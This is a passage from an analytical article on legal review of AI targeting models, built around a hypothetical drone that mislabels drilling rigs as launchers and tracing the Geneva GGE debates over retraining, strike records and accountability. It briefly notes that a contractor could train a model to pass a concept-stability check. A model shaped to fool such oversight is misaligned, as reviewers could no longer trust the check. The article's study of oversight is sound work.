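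The condition wouldn't protect the people at the well. If the model mistakes a rack of pipes for launch tubes, a drilling rig on grass gets the same score of 0.60 as a launcher. The reviewer would need test results on rigs to find out how often this happens, and might have to keep the drone away from villages altogether. The commander must also be able to follow the condition. Grass dries out and vehicles churn it up, so a road that met the condition in May might not meet it in August.

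An explanation that reveals no problem deserves less weight than one that does. The reviewer can treat "bare soil" in the report as a reason to demand more tests. If the report listed only tubes and tracks, the reviewer still shouldn't demand fewer tests, because the model could rely on something that the explanation method missed.

Proportionality depends mostly on rules about when and where the drone may fly. British policy helps here, although it goes further than the law. According to Liivoja, it requires the defence ministry to identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of military action, and to assess the effect on them. For the launcher model, these people would include the well crew, whom none of the model's concepts represent.

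Delegates in Geneva disagreed about the tests. The chair's August suggestions had dropped the word "realistic" from the requirement for simulations, and the ICRC proposed simulations that are representative of the expected environment as far as feasible. Utrecht University's delegate objected to removing "variable" before "environments", because armies could then test in a narrow range of conditions that don't reflect actual use. Britain questioned whether simulations were always necessary. With a finding about soil, the reviewer could specifically demand that the tests include rigs and excavators on several kinds of ground.

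Whether the reviewer can get this evidence depends partly on when they ask for it. According to the description of a March 2026 side event listed by UNODA and held by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, legal reviews are part of the procurement phase. States also specify how people will interact with a system during procurement. A reviewer who asks for stored concept scores before the army signs the contract will probably get them, but the request is much harder to meet after the army has bought 500 drones without the memory to store the scores.

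### When a modified system needs a new review

A review applies to the system the reviewers examined. If engineers retrain the launcher model on new images, it keeps the same name and job but may rely on different features. The ICRC's 2006 guide treats a weapon as new if a state modifies it in a way that changes its function, but it's harder to say when retraining does this.

The GGE's December text called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September the draft had a similar subparagraph, 39(b), with "substantial" in place of "significant". Russia wanted to delete it because its delegate thought legal review, as ordinarily understood, already covered modifications. The United States wanted to delete it or replace it with a test based on the legal result. A modification should then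 be reviewed if it could make a system unlawful in all circumstances, or substantially change the circumstances in which the system may lawfully be used.

Switzerland refused to support deleting the subparagraph, since the paragraph on new weapons doesn't explicitly mention modified ones. Chile called the subparagraph non-negotiable. Pakistan's delegate argued that legal reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Arab Emirates supported the threshold because it would spare states from reviewing every minor change.

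New Zealand raised the best objection to the threshold. It argued, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning, that a state may have to review a modification to find out whether its impact is substantial, so the state can't use the answer to decide whether to hold a review. New Zealand proposed covering any modification that "may affect" the relevant functions, or using the word "material". Britain also preferred "material", which its delegate said was more familiar to people who do legal reviews.

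According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair adopted "material" throughout the draft of 3 September, saying that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Peru welcomed the draft's continued coverage of modified systems. The new word may be easier for lawyers to apply, but New Zealand's objection still stands, because somebody has to find out what a modification did before anyone can call it material.

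Israel's delegate raised a different doubt, saying it wasn't clear why armies should take the provisions on legal reviews into account when they use a system, as opposed to when they develop it. That makes sense for a conventional shell, but the vendors of Maven's algorithms retrained them during the war in Ukraine, so development and use overlapped.

### Comparing concepts before and after retraining

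A comparison of concepts could serve as the cheap first check that New Zealand's objection calls for. Suppose the army retrains the launcher model after a month in dry terrain. The weight for "launch tubes" falls from 2.0 to 1.2, and the weight for "bare soil" rises from 1.5 to 2.3. Everything else stays the same. These are the scores before and after, where a positive score means "launcher":

| Vehicle | Old score | New score |
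|---|---|---|
| The vehicle at the village | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| Real launcher on grass | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Excavator on bare soil | 0.35 | 1.07 |
| Vehicle on bare soil, no tubes or tracks | −0.15 | 0.57 |

The new model still gives the vehicle at the village a probability of about 0.88. If the army tested the model only on launchers filmed on dry ground, it would see no reason for a new review. But the model now labels every vehicle on bare soil a launcher, including a wheeled farm truck, and it misses launchers on grass. The concept weights show both changes immediately.

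An army could turn this into a routine:

1. Before the first review, set aside reference images of launchers, rigs, excavators and trucks on several kinds of ground, and keep them out of all training.
2. Train several copies of the approved model on the same data from different random starting points, and record how much their concept contributions differ anyway.
3. After each retraining, calculate the contributions and the minimal sets again on the reference images.
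4. Send the model back to the reviewers if a contribution has moved outside the range found in step 2, or if any set of concepts without a weapon part has become newly sufficient for "launcher".

In the example, the last condition would stop the retrained model, because "bare soil" has become sufficient alone. It would also catch some changes that don't involve training. If a commander lowered the old model's cut-off from a probability of 0.5 to 0.4, the farm truck's 0.46 would be enough for the label. The contributions would not change, so comparing them alone would miss this.

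Comparing a model's explanations before and after retraining has several weaknesses as a check. Retraining can change what a concept's direction stands for, so the direction labelled "launch tubes" may respond to something else in the new model. Methods that discover concepts automatically may return a different list each time they are run. Comparing explanations would be useless if they were unfaithful both before and after retraining. A contractor who knows about the check could also train a model to pass it.

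A change in the concepts should therefore be able to trigger a review, but the army shouldn't skip a review just because the concepts are stable. A new sensor, a new type of target, a move to another region or the removal of the officer who approves strikes would each require a review even if the model hadn't changed. The army could also repeat the test that swaps the parts and the ground. This takes longer, but it works even if the contractor won't let anyone look inside the model.

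Legal review may be too slow to keep up with retraining. Maven's team needed days to adapt its algorithms to a new place, while a full legal review can take months. The US Food and Drug Administration faces a similar problem with medical AI, and it lets device makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance. A weapons reviewer could likewise approve limits within which engineers may retrain the launcher model. The Pentagon's directive already requires tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work, and those tests could include the reference images.

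### Reviewing parts of a network

The September report may also have widened what states have to review. The GGE's drafts had described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology. The adopted report refers instead to weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

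Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts that reviewers can always tell in advance which equipment makes up a weapon. A weather station may supply useful data to a missile battery, but it isn't functionally integrated with the battery, which can fire without the data. "Operating together" is a looser test. In a network, the same sensor may find one target and merely confirm another, so the combination that makes up the weapon can change. Sari concludes that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might need review under Article 36 simply because it could feed into an autonomous attack. It is unclear whether states intended this.

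The unarmed drone sends its labels to an artillery battery. If the battery's software fires on those labels without human intervention, the drone's vision model is arguably part of an autonomous weapon. A legal reviewer who examined only the guns would miss the vision model, which mistakes rigs for launchers.

Concept evidence could show whether two components of a network make the same mistakes. Suppose a satellite's model has to confirm each label from the drone's model, and each mislabels 5% of civilian vehicles. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.25% of the time, or about 2.5 of the 990 ordinary vehicles in the earlier example. If both models rely on bare soil, they may be wrong about the same vehicles, and the satellite's check could leave nearly all of the 49.5 false alarms in place. A reviewer who saw that the models relied on similar concepts would have reason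 to suspect shared errors, and would then need to test the models together.

### What a record of a strike should hold

The demand for traceability matters most after something has gone wrong, but states disagree about how far the law obliges them to investigate. Russia wanted to delete the GGE's paragraph on internal investigations because it saw the paragraph as interference in domestic affairs. The United States argued that the paragraph presented good practice as an obligation. Pakistan's delegate answered that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that the text let each state decide how to investigate.

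Even states that accept the duty may mean different things by "records". India called for tracing and record keeping throughout a weapon's life, but it wanted them in order to keep these weapons away from terrorists and other armed groups. Serial numbers and transfer papers would be enough for that, but they wouldn't help anyone find out why the drone fired at the village.

For that, an investigator would need the following:

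| Item | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Original sensor data, with time and position | What the camera could see |
| Exact model, settings and cut-off | Whether the same software gives the same label again |
| Lineage of the training data | Who supplied and labelled the images, and how many showed rigs |
| Label, score and box | What the system put out at the time |
| Orders, review conditions and test reports | What people knew and permitted |
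| The screen as the officer saw it | What information the officer had |
| The officer's actions, with times | Whether the officer zoomed in, changed a concept or hesitated |
| Concept scores and regions | What the label appears to have rested on |

If a model gave no explanations, the army could still keep every item except the last. With the other seven, an investigator could reproduce the label, see from the frame that the cylinders were pipes, and find that the training data included hardly any rigs. That would be enough to establish what happened and who knew about the gap in the data. The drone's patrol would have no screen or approval to record, so the orders and the review conditions would matter more.

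The concept scores add a reason for the error. If "launch tubes" had a high score and its outline lay on the pipes, engineers should add images of pipes to the training data. If most of the score came from the soil, more images of pipes would help little. The investigator still has to check that the explanation is faithful but, unlike the officer, can do this by running the stored model on images of other rigs, with and without pipes, even though the vehicle is gone.

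Recording a strike is technically easy, but the record may be hard to preserve. An uncompressed high-definition frame takes up about six megabytes, so one frame for each of 1,000 vehicles would fit on a cheap memory card. But if the drone is itself the munition, the strike destroys the card. The drone would have to transmit its record before impact, perhaps while the enemy is jamming its radio. A layer's 2,048 activations take up only about eight kilobytes, so they might get through when a full frame can't. Designers should still have the drone send at least a compressed picture with them, because otherwise nobody could check whether the "launch tubes" were actually pipes.

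An army should also record alerts that didn't lead to a strike. If it records only strikes, an investigator can't tell whether the officer approved every alert or had refused the previous twenty. Chile's delegate argued that investigation mechanisms should be part of continuous safeguards rather than merely react to violations. Someone who read the logs every week might notice that the system had reported "launch tubes" on three drilling rigs before the drone attacked a fourth.

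### Explanations made afterwards

If the launcher model is a bottleneck model, an investigator who reruns it will get the same concept scores, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Otherwise, the investigator has to choose an explanation method, a list of concepts and perhaps a set of example pictures. Each choice can change the result, as the choice of pictures did for Ramaswamy and colleagues.

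An army under suspicion could try several methods and publish the explanation that suits it best. An explanation that emphasized the tubes would make the strike look like an understandable mistake, while one that emphasized the soil would make the model look unfit for use. The best protection is to commit to a method in advance, ideally as a condition of the legal review, and to store its settings with the model. A second team could then repeat the analysis with a method it chooses, and the investigators should report both results.

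An explanation made after an attack also can't show what the officer knew. Suppose the screen displayed tubes and tracks, and a later analysis found that the model had relied heavily on the soil. Under the law, investigators must judge the officer on the information reasonably available before the attack, so only the display is relevant to the officer's decision, while the later analysis is relevant to the work of the engineers, testers and reviewers. An investigator who confused the two could blame the officer for ignoring a warning that the screen never showed.

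### Secrecy

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in the GGE's report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state can take that position with other governments and still demand all three from its own contractors.

Reviewers may need more access to a model to explain its outputs than to test it. If the contractor gives them a sealed copy, they can test it on thousands of images, because they need only the labels it produces. Most concept methods require the activations inside the model, and some require its weights. A state that buys a drone abroad may never get either. It might get a bottleneck model that displays its concept scores, but without access to the model's internals, it would have to trust the seller that the "launch tubes" score responds to launch tubes.

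People outside the government usually get much less, as Airwars found when it investigated Maven. A state could make later tampering detectable without revealing its secrets by giving a court or an independent inspector a cryptographic hash of the record soon after each strike. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, but an inspector with the right clearance could later use it to check that the file was the original. This check wouldn't show that the record was complete or truthful when the army made it.

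### Who answers for the strike

Türkiye's delegate told the GGE that it remains unsettled which individual is responsible, and on what factual basis, when a system selects and engages a target without human intervention. The chair replied that this was why the draft included terms such as traceability. Bangladesh's delegate said that autonomy must not become a legal shield, but accepted that commanders, programmers and manufacturers wouldn't be automatically liable and that the ordinary rules for proving a crime would still apply.

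Those rules limit what a better record can achieve. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who mistook a drilling rig for a launcher has probably not committed one. The record may mainly help to clear that officer. It could be more damaging to a manager who had read a test report about the system's fault with rigs and removed the warning from the instructions. In that case, the report and the edited instructions are the important evidence, and the explanation connects the known fault to this strike.

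That connection can be hard to make. Suppose the vehicle at the village was a rig, and the model mistook its pipes for tubes and counted the soil as evidence of a launcher. With the same scores as before, correcting one mistake would leave the label at "launcher", but correcting both would change it. The engineer who left rigs out of the training data and the person who collected pictures of launchers only on bare ground can each truthfully say that the label would have been the same without their mistake.

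Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They don't usually let both fire-setters go free. A table of contributions would show investigators that they have such a case, but they would still need a legal rule to decide it and would need to know whether each person could have foreseen the harm.

The officer may get the blame simply because the officer's part is the best documented. A log entry such as "approved after 3.8 seconds, did not zoom in" looks like negligence, but less so if the log also shows 59 alerts in the queue and an order to clear them in four minutes. The record should therefore include the pace commanders set and the number of people they assigned to the work.

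Better explanations could make this danger worse. If the screen had shown "bare soil, +1.35", the officer would have had a better chance of stopping the strike, but the army could also have used the display as proof that the officer had been warned. The railway experiment showed that people don't always recognise a bad reason when they see it.

The American delegation wanted to move the GGE's provision on automation bias into the measures on responsibility and accountability, because it saw the bias as fundamentally a challenge for personnel. But designers and commanders also influence how easily people defer to a machine. Chile's delegate was more careful, pointing out that the existence of this risk doesn't determine who is accountable in a particular case. An investigator would have to ask whether the officer involved had the time, training and information to disagree with the model.

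The families of the well crew may not need to prove that any individual committed a crime, because a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone. The families' lawyers would want to show that the attackers didn't do everything feasible to verify the target. The original video and the times of the officer's actions would be better evidence of that than the concept scores.
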